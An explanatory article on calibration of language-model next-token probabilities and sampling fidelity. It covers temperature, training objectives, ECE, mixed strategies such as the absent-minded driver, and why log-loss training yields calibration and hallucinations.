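# Calibration of next-token probabilities in base and instruction-tuned language models, and what it implies for choosing at random

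## Background: how a language model's probabilities become a choice

A language model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by drawing from these probabilities, one piece at a time. Researchers mostly study the probabilities as forecasts. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right, so that out of many answers given 70%, about 70% are right. The probabilities also affect what the model does, because the random draw is the source of chance in its behaviour.

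Suppose a model concludes that it should pick A over B two times in three, but has no dice or random-number tool. The only randomness is in the draw of its next token, so that draw determines how often A comes up over many runs. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on target probabilities that included two-thirds. None of the six met the targets reliably until Foster supplied a random-number generator.

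### Tokens, logits and the draw

A language model's tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. The network takes the tokens so far as input and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not sum to 1, so the softmax function converts them to probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. These probabilities form the next-token distribution.

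*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service agent has four candidate next tokens: look up the order (logit 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). The exponentials of these logits are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to roughly 19.1. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%.

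To draw a token, the software lays these probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so that "look up the order" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.637, "escalate" covers 0.637 to 0.839, and so on. It generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

If the distribution puts two-thirds on A, sampling will pick A two-thirds of the time, and ordinary pseudo-random generators are more than good enough for this. Under fixed conditions, the network's computation involves no chance, and the same distribution with the same random number always gives the same token. Deployed systems do vary for other reasons. Hydari and Iqbal mention small numerical differences that depend on which requests a provider processes together, but nobody could use those to hit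 a chosen frequency. The opening question therefore comes down to whether the model's distribution puts two-thirds on A when it answers.

Many current models write out a passage of reasoning before they answer, so the answer depends on hundreds of random draws. The frequency of A is then the average of its probability after each possible passage, weighted by how likely that passage is. Suppose 60% of the reasoning passages end at a point where A has a probability of 95%, and the other 40% at a point where A has a probability of 25%. Then A comes up in 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 67% of runs, although the model's probability for A just before it answers is always either 95% or 25%.

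### Temperature and truncation

Most systems let the user or the provider reshape the distribution before the draw. The commonest setting is temperature, written T. The software divides every logit by T before applying softmax, which comes to the same thing as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A distribution with 70% on A and 30% on B stays the same at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, so the probabilities become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 84% and 16%. At T = 2, the exponent is one half, so they become 0.837 and 0.548, which rescale to about 60% and 40%. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token. Software that offers a temperature of exactly 0 generally just picks that token, since the formula would divide by zero.

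The plan to choose A two times in three therefore depends on the temperature, which the model usually does not control. A two-thirds probability becomes 80% at T = 0.5 and about 59% at T = 2. An even split does not change, because equal probabilities stay equal at every temperature.

Top-p truncation keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, under the name nucleus sampling, after finding that the tens of thousands of improbable tokens, each rare on its own, together turned up often enough to derail a text. A related method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens. Truncation loses little when a model writes prose, but it can eliminate an option entirely when the model makes a deliberate choice. With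 top-p at 0.9, for example, a model that puts 95% on A and 5% on B never picks B.

Foster switched off both kinds of truncation for the three models with downloadable weights. The providers of the three commercial models do not disclose all their sampler settings, so someone who sees only the answers cannot be certain how closely those answers follow the model's original distribution.

### How training sets the probabilities

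Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as the sum, over all positions in the text, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Training aims to maximize this sum. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model.

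Base models continue text, whether or not the continuation answers a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and eventually to fragments of web pages about gambling law and plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

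Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from prompts paired with good replies. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on different text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the objective. People mark which of two replies they prefer, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those preferences. The language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning updates the model token by token, while RLHF works on the whole response and also trains the model on what to avoid.

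Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses a chosen and a rejected reply to each prompt, but trains the language model directly on these pairs, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not use human preferences. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model saw in training, describes the usual method, in which a fixed, rule-based program checks each reply (for instance, against the known answer to a mathematics problem) and gives either full reward or none.

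*Olmo 3* (2025), by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, describes the whole training sequence. The team released the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then continued the same kind of training in two shorter stages on more specialised text. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning followed. For the larger "Think" model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

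The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models is not entirely sharp. The Olmo team put instructions and worked reasoning into the later base-model data to prepare the model for the training that followed. A current base model may therefore have seen a good deal of assistant-like text, which limits what comparisons before and after instruction tuning can show.

### Measuring calibration

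A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. To check this, researchers collect many predictions, group them by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that turned out correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident model fall below it.

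Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, use the standard form, with ten groups, or bins, each ten percentage points wide:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of predictions, |B_m| the number in bin m, and acc and conf the bin's accuracy and average confidence. An invented example with 100 questions, whose answers happen to fall in three of the bins:

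| Average confidence | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.09, which means the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by nine percentage points on average. Nearly all of that difference comes from its highest-confidence answers.

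In multiple-choice tests, researchers can measure a model's confidence directly from its next-token distribution. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D at the point where its answer should begin. By this measure, instruction-tuned models tend to be less well calibrated than the base models they came from, as OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023.

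A low ECE doesn't show that a model can identify correct answers. A model that gave 25% to every option of every four-option question would be useless, but its ECE on this measure would be zero because exactly a quarter of the options are correct. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a bin, so ECE depends somewhat on the bin boundaries.

### Measuring a mix

When a model picks A over B according to a plan, there may be no correct answer for its confidence to match. What needs checking is whether the frequencies agree with the plan. The usual measure is total variation distance, which Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, define as half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

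$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. If the model plans to pick A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, but picks A 90% of the time, each option's probability is off by 0.233, so the distance is 0.233. About 23 of every 100 choices would have to change to match the plan.

Distances can be far larger than that. Arabi and colleagues told a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, a distance of at least 0.67. They took that figure directly from the next-token distribution, so chance in sampling cannot explain it.

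When researchers can only count a model's answers, chance affects the measured error. Even a perfect sampler would miss its target slightly in any finite run. Foster calculates that its average error would be about 2.5 percentage points with 120 choices at each target probability and about 1.3 points with 480, so errors of that size don't indicate failure.

### Why a model might need to randomise

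A mixed strategy is a plan to choose among actions with set probabilities. The textbook example is matching pennies, in which two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. If the pennies match, the first player wins the other's penny; if they differ, the second player wins the first's. A player who always makes the same choice loses every round to an opponent who knows it. Only an even mix prevents an opponent who knows the probabilities from gaining on average. If the first player shows heads two times in three, for example, the second player can show tails every time and win two rounds in three, for an average gain of a third of a penny per round.

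Changing the prizes can change the equilibrium probabilities. In Foster's version of the game, the player called Row wants to match and the player called Column wants to differ. Foster multiplied Row's prize for one of the two matches, Top with Left, by a factor k. In equilibrium Column then plays Left with probability 1/k, so one time in four when k is 4. Column's own prizes have not changed, but if Column played Left more often, Row would do better by always playing Top. A player in such a game has to produce an uneven probability, so treating every random choice as a coin flip would not work.

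A model may have a reason to randomise even with no opponent. Companies run many copies of a single model, and two copies with the same prompt may have no way to tell their situations apart. If so, any fixed rule makes them do the same thing, and they can act differently only by chance.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats such a family of copies as one player with imperfect recall, meaning a player who lacks information at one point that it had at another. Its example is a recommendation system that runs on many people's phones to find out what users like, and is out of contact with its owner for a day. If every phone follows the same fixed rule, all users see the same content and the owner learns very little, whereas randomising on each phone lets the system try many things at once. *Decision Making under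 Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of an AI agent that developers test in simulation. The agent cannot tell the simulation from real use and does not remember whether it has already been tested.

How much chance is the right amount depends on the payoffs, and the best-known example happens to give two-thirds. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe an absent-minded driver who has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home. Home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and the driver cannot remember whether one has already gone by. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. Neither ever gets home. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit gets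 home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², for an expected payoff of

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

A coin toss at each exit yields 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which yields 4/3, and any other probability earns less.

The driver can also stand for a group. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a 1957 interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation of many agents who share the same interests and act at different moments. Two copies of a language model, called one after the other with identical prompts, fit that description well, and each should continue with probability 2/3.

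The gain also depends on making a fresh, independent draw at each exit. Tossing a coin once in the bar to choose a plan for the whole trip can never beat the best fixed plan, because it only averages the payoffs of the plans it picks from. Two copies of a model given the same random seed and the same prompt would, under identical conditions, draw the same tokens, so they would both continue or both exit. Even with the probability of continuing set at the optimal two-thirds, they would earn 1 two times in three and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.67, which is less than the 1 they would earn by always continuing.

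## Three things that "calibrated" can mean, and why none guarantees another

Researchers often describe base models as well calibrated. That might suggest that a base model would do well as the absent-minded driver, who needs to continue two times in three. It doesn't follow, because the word "calibrated" covers three different properties. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, for instance, use it for random samples that match a target distribution, which has little to do with forecasting. The three properties need separate names:

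| Property | What a probability of 70% on A means | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration to text | A will probably be the next token | How often such tokens come next in a body of text |
| Calibration to facts | A is probably the right answer | How often such answers are right |
| Sampling fidelity | The model will choose A in 70% of runs | The probability in an instruction or plan |

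### Three standards of correctness

Calibration to text compares a model's probabilities with a body of writing. Take every position in the text and every token the model might have expected there. Among all the cases in which the model gave a token probability z, that token should actually come next in a fraction z:

$$\Pr(\text{next token is } t \mid \text{model gives } t \text{ probability } z) = z$$

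Calibration in this sense doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If the text is full of mistakes, the model should assign high probability to mistakes. The model doesn't need to be very capable, either. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) points out that old trigram models, which predict each token from the previous two, are naturally calibrated in this sense even though they mostly produce gibberish.

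A stricter test checks one context at a time. Suppose the training text contained "cats are fluffy" 1,000 times and "cats are sleek" 2,000 times. A comment under the online essay *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality* suggests checking whether the model then gives "fluffy" half the probability of "sleek" after "cats are". A model that passed such tests in every context would be a perfect predictor of its training text.

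Calibration to facts, which expected calibration error measures, is judged against an answer key or later events. The model's confidence may come from the probabilities of the answer letters or from a number the model writes out. These two measurements can disagree, even for the same model on the same question.

Sampling fidelity is how closely a model's choices match a target distribution, rather than a text or an answer key. If π(a) is the target probability of action a, the model should choose a with probability π(a) each time it gets the prompt. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) calls this task "probabilistic instruction following". The prompt may state the probabilities, or the model may have to infer which ones suit the situation. The driver's probability of two-thirds must be inferred unless the prompt states it.

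Fidelity also applies to actions, which are often longer than one token. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "move left" and "move right", which begin with the same token. The probability of going left therefore depends on the model's probabilities for the token after "move".

### A perfect predictor of people is a poor die

Suppose a model predicts human writing perfectly, and its prompt ends just after one person asks another for a random number from 1 to 10. People say 7 too often when asked this. If 7 makes up 30% of such replies in the training text, the model will give 7 a probability of 30% and be perfectly calibrated to text.

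A uniform choice would give 7 only 10%, so the total variation distance from the target is at least 0.2. Better prediction would not help, because a cruder model that had not learned the human preference for 7 would choose more uniformly. Instruction-tuned models can also be strongly biased towards one number. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 7 in 97% of calls when asked for a random number from 1 to 10.

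People also get the order of random choices wrong. When they invent a series of coin tosses, they switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time, whereas a fair coin switches half the time. *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality* reports that GPT-4 switched 60.8% of the time over five sequences of 100 tosses. It switched 52% of the time after a single head or tail, and 79% of the time after three in a row. A player who follows a sequence like this can choose heads half the time and still lose at matching pennies, because the opponent can bet on a switch after every run.

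The resemblance to people suggests that some of the habit may have come from predicting human writing. We can't tell from this result how much, because GPT-4 was already instruction-tuned and the essay does not compare its tosses with the training text.

### From text to facts

Suppose people who write "I'm 90% sure" are right only 75% of the time. A model that imitates them faithfully will make the same claims with the same confidence, so it will be overconfident by 15 percentage points even though it accurately predicts what people write.

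In a comment on the blogger dynomight's 2023 article *Are language models good at making predictions?*, Tao Lin wrote that base models were in some cases perfectly calibrated, while chat models were poorly calibrated. dynomight found this intuitive, reasoning that next-token training rewards good probabilities for tokens, which might carry over to the percentages a model writes.

Another reader, Sune, disagreed. If a model continues a story many times, Sune argued, the share of continuations in which an event happens should be a well-calibrated forecast of that event. This assumes that the prompt includes representative details and that stories in the training text don't favour particular endings. A model that writes "70%" is instead predicting which number a writer would put there, so the number should be reliable only if the forecasts in the training text were reliable, which Sune thought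 very unlikely. dynomight accepted the argument.

A third reader, justinpombrio, added that if people rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, a model would copy the rounding, which would limit its calibration. Rounding is probably a smaller problem than this suggests, because it moves a forecast by at most five percentage points, and a forecaster who rounds both 67% and 73% to 70% can still be right about 70% of the time. The more serious problem, which justinpombrio also raised, is that the people the model imitates are badly calibrated.

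Probabilities on answer letters are more likely to be calibrated to facts. If the training text consists of exam questions followed by correct answers, the next letter is the right answer, so a model calibrated to the text is also calibrated to the facts. The two kinds of calibration differ when the text contains errors. If two-thirds of the pages that answer some question repeat a popular mistake, a perfect predictor of those pages gives the mistake a probability of two-thirds. One such question doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated to the facts, since a calibrated model should be wrong on about a third of the answers to which it gives a probability of two-thirds. A test with many of these questions would show that it is overconfident.

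A model can also be calibrated to facts without being calibrated to text. For example, a program that gave well-calibrated weather forecasts only in Latin would predict the next word of an English web page very badly.

### Right on average, wrong on every prompt

Both kinds of calibration pool many cases, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Kalai and Vempala mention a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day. If the chance is 50% on half the days of the year and 10% on the other half, the forecaster says 30% every day and is perfectly calibrated, even though each forecast is off by 20 percentage points.

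A calibrated model can also make random choices with the wrong probabilities. Suppose that in some body of text, people follow instructions to choose at random, using dice to match the requested probabilities exactly. Half the instructions specify a 90% probability of A, and half specify 50%. A model that gives A a probability of 70% after every instruction is calibrated to this text, because A follows 70% of the time overall. But when the model carries out the instructions itself, it chooses A too rarely when the instruction specifies 90% and too often when it specifies 50%. In both cases, the total variation distance from the requested distribution is 0.2.

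When a model faces a single decision, it doesn't help that its errors cancel out across prompts. If the driver's probability of continuing is too high, having one that is too low on another prompt does not help the driver get home. Requests for a random choice are also rare in ordinary text, so a model could handle all of them badly with almost no effect on its average calibration.

### Describing a probability and carrying it out

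A model that can report the right probability may still not choose at that rate. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a target of 70% A and 30% B. It gave 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, but chose A in all 200 calls when asked to draw one outcome per call. Swapping the two probabilities moved the choice to B, so the instruction determined which option the model chose but did not produce a mix. *Failure to Mix* (2025) similarly found that a model's first choice follows something like a step function of the requested probability.

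Describing the target distribution in this experiment was easy because the prompt stated it. A second experiment by Jang and colleagues is more informative because GPT-4o had to work out the distribution itself. For 100 questions from American opinion surveys, the model estimated how the public's answers were spread, and its estimates were on average a total variation distance of 0.22 from the real results. When GPT-4o instead answered each question as 100 different people, each with a stated age, income, party and so on, the pooled answers were about twice as far away, at 0.46.

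Part of the problem was that the simulated people rarely changed their answers. In a smaller set of repeated trials, 57% of person-question pairs produced the same answer all 50 times. Some real people would be that consistent, so this figure alone does not prove an error. The proof is that the simulated answers were further from the survey results than GPT-4o's estimate of public opinion was.

A device can also have perfect fidelity without being calibrated to anything. For example, a short program could read the roll of a fair die and print A for 1 to 4 and B for 5 or 6. It would print A with probability exactly two-thirds, but it doesn't predict text or estimate whether claims are true.

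A language model can do the program's job if it is given the result of the die roll. Gu and colleagues found that powerful models could convert a random seed in the prompt into a sample from a target distribution, at least when the conversion was not too complicated. The same models failed when they had to sample directly. In the die example, a model that follows the rule puts almost all its probability on A after a roll of 2 and almost all of it on B after a roll of 6. Its next-token distribution never needs to put two-thirds on A, because the die roll already makes A the right answer two-thirds of the time.

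### Calibrated on which questions?

Calibration to facts depends on the set of questions, and any model that isn't omniscient is miscalibrated on some set. A comment under *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality* explains how to build such a set by collecting false statements to which the model gives a probability above 50%. If the model is then asked to choose between each statement and its negation, it will choose the wrong one every time with more than 50% confidence.

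A model's measured calibration depends on which questions are counted, even when the model and its answers stay the same. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with 70% confidence, and gets 70 right. It is perfectly calibrated on all 100. On the 30 it got wrong, its accuracy is zero, so its expected calibration error is 0.70. On the 70 it got right, it is underconfident by 30 points.

A test built from known mistakes would be unfair, but milder selection is hard to avoid. The essay reports that when GPT-4 guessed which of two American cities was larger, it was 73% confident on average and right 53% of the time. The pairs were deliberately close in size, and the gap might well have shrunk or disappeared with easier ones. The test also used only 34 pairs, and the essay's 95% interval for the accuracy runs from 35% to just over 70%.

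dynomight's article used a much larger test, of about 5,000 questions from the prediction-market site Manifold. GPT-4 had to write down a probability for each. Events it put at 20% happened 35–40% of the time, and events it put at 80% happened 60–75% of the time. It was well calibrated on sports and very badly calibrated on questions in the "personal" category. Some of the questions in the collection concerned the plans of strangers, such as whether the person asking would reach a New York airport by two o'clock. Splitting the predictions by category and probability left an average of only about 16 in each group, so the curves for individual categories are noisy.

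The GPT-4 report's comparison of calibration before and after RLHF has the same limitation. It used a multiple-choice exam, and a model that becomes less calibrated on one exam may not become less calibrated on every other kind of question. Calibration to text similarly depends on which text is tested. A model calibrated on its training data as a whole may be poorly calibrated on legal contracts or on requests for random numbers.

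A single prompt can test sampling fidelity, but a good result with one wording may not hold for another. Gu and colleagues asked for a uniform choice from the list left, right, up, down, fire, and the answers favoured "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, which did not change the target, the answers favoured "left" and "right".

### Belief and policy

A next-token distribution can represent a belief or a policy. In a base model, 80% on A is a forecast that the text will probably continue with A. Once developers train the model to give replies that people rate highly, 80% on A is how often the model will say A, and there may be no good reason to give the less likely answer 20% of the time.

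Suppose the evidence a model has about a question makes A 80% likely and B 20% likely, and a rater gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. If the model says A with probability p, its expected score is

$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

The score is highest at p = 1. Over many such questions, a model that samples from its belief says A 80% of the time and is right 68% of the time, while a model that always says A is right 80% of the time. But the second model looks worse calibrated if researchers read confidence from the next-token probabilities. Its confidence is 100% and its accuracy is 80%, so its expected calibration error is 0.20, compared with zero for the base model. The model has lost no information about the question. A person who thought A was 80% likely and had to answer in one word would also say A every time.

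Always giving the likelier answer is not lying, and it can make a model more useful, although the GPT-4 result led some readers to suspect that RLHF was training the model to lie. Kalai and Vempala's work suggests another reason to move away from the base model's probabilities. They consider sentences about who ate what, where and when. After "tuna", a good predictor should give substantial probability to words such as "sandwich" and "salad". If the model writes whole sentences by sampling from such probabilities, most of them will be false. Kalai and Vempala prove that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model must make up arbitrary facts like these at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data, even if that data contains no errors. If half of them appear only once, about half of what the model writes about such things will be false. Training can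 reduce that rate, but it may make the model less calibrated.

The policy reading does not fully explain GPT-4's calibration after RLHF, which was much better for probabilities between 10% and 40% than for those between 60% and 90%. A model that always gave its best answer would have almost no probabilities in either range. Concentrated probabilities also don't prove that the knowledge survived. To check, researchers need to measure the model's belief another way, for instance by asking it how sure it is.

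A suitable reward would make that answer trustworthy. Suppose the model has to state a probability r that A is correct, and loses the squared difference between r and the outcome, counted as 1 if A is correct and 0 if not. With an 80% chance that A is correct, the expected loss is

$$0.8(1-r)^2 + 0.2r^2$$

This is smallest at r = 0.8, so the best policy is to write "80%" every time. The next-token distribution would then be concentrated on a single reply, and that reply would state the belief accurately. Human raters probably don't score confidence this carefully. If they prefer replies that sound sure, training on their ratings shapes the stated percentage as much as the answer. GPT-4's overconfident forecasts on Manifold are consistent with that, but without the base model's forecasts for comparison, we can't tell whether post-training caused the overconfidence.

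A trained model can also learn a mixed policy, such as choosing "continue" two-thirds of the time, if training rewards it for doing so. Rating one reply at a time rarely does, because the rater sees only "continue" or "exit" and not the probability behind it. The score of 0.2 + 0.6p is a straight line, so it is highest at one end. The absent-minded driver's payoff of 4p − 3p² is a curve that peaks at two-thirds, because the same p applies at both exits. For a fair coin toss, a rater with no preference would score heads and tails equally. The model would then get the same score whatever probability it gave heads, so the ratings would not keep it at 50%.

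## Why next-token training produces calibrated probabilities

If the coin tosses in a body of text come up heads half the time, the pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives heads a probability of 50%, and it rises as the probability moves away from 50%. The same pressure applies to every token in the text. A rater who likes heads and tails equally, by contrast, gives the model no reason to keep heads at 50%.

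### Log loss is lowest at the true frequency

Pretraining maximizes the sum of log-probabilities, which is the same as minimizing its negative, known as log loss or cross-entropy. A token to which the model gave probability q adds −ln q to the loss, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

Suppose the next word in some context is A 70% of the time and B the other 30%. A model that gives A a probability of q then has an average loss of

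$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

| Probability given to A | Loss when A comes | Loss when B comes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

If A comes up 70% of the time and B the other 30%, raising the model's probability for A from 70% to 90% lowers the loss by about 0.25 nats each time A comes up, but raises it by 1.10 nats each time B does. When the model gives A probability q, the slope of the average loss is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7.

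*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) defines a proper loss as one whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Log loss and the squared penalty on a stated confidence are both proper. A score that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one is not proper, because the expected score is highest when the model always gives the more likely answer.

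The result is the same with more than two possible tokens. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) splits the log loss into a constant and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's and is zero only when the two are identical. In the example the constant is 0.61 nats. Even a perfect predictor has this loss, because the context doesn't determine whether A or B comes next. Predicting 90% adds a divergence of 0.15 nats. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, so it pushes the model towards the frequencies in its example replies.

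On the training text itself, the best possible prediction gives each token a probability equal to its share of all the tokens that follow the same string. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls these shares the empirical next-token distribution. In the earlier "cats are" example, the best probability for "fluffy" is one-third if only "fluffy" and "sleek" ever follow.

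But most long strings occur only once, so the count gives 100% to whichever token followed. A model that matched the counts everywhere would have memorized its training text and would be badly overconfident on new text. Błasiok and colleagues think this explains why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Developers trained those networks to fit small datasets almost perfectly, so a low training loss was a poor guide to the loss on new images. Language models train on so much text, often in a single pass, that lowering the loss on the training text also lowers it on new text.

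### Calibration without perfect prediction

No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, so the argument so far doesn't show that real models are calibrated. Even the best model of a given type can be miscalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give an example using logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

In their example, the "no" cases lie evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and an equal number of "yes" cases lie evenly between −1 and 3. Where the ranges overlap, from −1 to 1, the right probability of "yes" is 50%. An S-shaped curve can't stay flat there and then jump, so the one with the lowest log loss climbs from about 19% to about 81% across the overlap. Cases predicted at 80% therefore turn out "yes" only half the time.

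Relabelling the predictions so that every 80% becomes 50% would fix the miscalibration, but logistic regression cannot do this. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its outputs would lower its expected loss. This holds for any strictly proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest only when the prediction is the true probability.

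If events given a 90% probability happen 70% of the time, relabelling 90% as 70% lowers the loss by an average of 0.15 nats per prediction. If events at every confidence level already happen at the stated rate, any relabelling raises the loss. A calibrated predictor may still be far from perfect. A forecaster who always gives the annual average chance of rain can't reduce the loss by relabelling, although a better forecaster would have a much lower loss.

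A large neural network can learn to adjust its output probabilities, since a few extra layers are enough to compute the correction. If training continues until no such easy improvement remains, the network should be close to calibrated. It is plausible that training reaches this point, but this has not been proved for the networks that companies build.

The pressure toward calibration is also weak when the error is small. Predicting 72% where the truth is 70% raises the expected log loss by only about 0.001 nats, less than a hundredth of the increase from predicting 90%. For squared loss, Błasiok and colleagues prove that the loss can be reduced by at least the square of a smoothed version of the calibration error. An error of 0.1 therefore allows a reduction of at least 0.01, but an error of 0.01 may allow only 0.0001, which training could easily miss.

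### Miscalibration as a slope

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this reasoning to whole responses. Take questions about people's birthdays, with answers in a fixed day-and-month format. Each question has 364 wrong dates, and Kalai and colleagues set a threshold at one divided by that number, or about 0.27%. Let A be the set of responses to which the model gives more than this. Their measure of miscalibration, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to A and the share of the training data that falls in A:

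$$\delta = \bigl|\hat p(A) - p(A)\bigr|$$

If the model gives these responses 80% in total but they make up only 70% of the data, δ is 0.1.

Now multiply the probability of every response in A by a factor s, and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to 1. For a single prompt, the average loss changes by

$$\ln\bigl(1-\hat p(A)+s\,\hat p(A)\bigr) - p(A)\ln s$$

At s = 1, where the probabilities are unchanged, the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), which is 0.1 in the example. This is positive, so the loss falls as s drops below 1. The loss is lowest at an s of about 0.58, which brings the total for A down to 70% and lowers the loss by 0.028 nats per response. With many prompts and a single s, the slope is the average of p̂(A) − p(A) over the prompts.

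If δ isn't zero, some rescaling lowers the loss. So if the network is flexible enough to approximate that rescaling, δ must be small once training has stopped improving the loss. The same argument would apply to any model fit to text by minimizing log loss, not only next-token predictors.

A small δ is a much weaker condition than a small expected calibration error. Suppose a forecaster says 60% on half of the days with forecasts above some threshold, and 90% on the other half. It rains on 80% of the 60% days and 70% of the 90% days. The average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 75%, so a check at this one threshold finds no error, although every forecast is off by 20 points. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with no knowledge of language can have a δ of zero by giving every possible response the same probability. No response then exceeds the threshold, so A is empty.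 In the *Nature* version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a small δ "a weak form" of calibration.

### The cost in made-up facts

Kalai and colleagues need only a weak form of calibration to prove that base models will make false statements even if their training data has no errors. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above the threshold, and test the classifier on an even mixture of valid statements from the training distribution and random errors. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least twice the classifier's error rate, minus δ and minus the ratio of valid responses to possible errors.

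For birthdays that ratio is only 2/364, since each question has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier is wrong 30% of the time and δ is 0.01, the model must give a wrong date in at least 58% of its responses. A model that never makes an error must either classify such statements almost perfectly or have a large δ.

Kalai and Vempala showed earlier that calibrated models make up arbitrary facts at about the rate at which such facts appear only once in training. Their result uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, about 20% of such statements in further text would concern birthdays that are not in the training text. A calibrated model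 assigns about that much probability to unseen facts. It has no basis for separating the true unseen dates from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to false dates.

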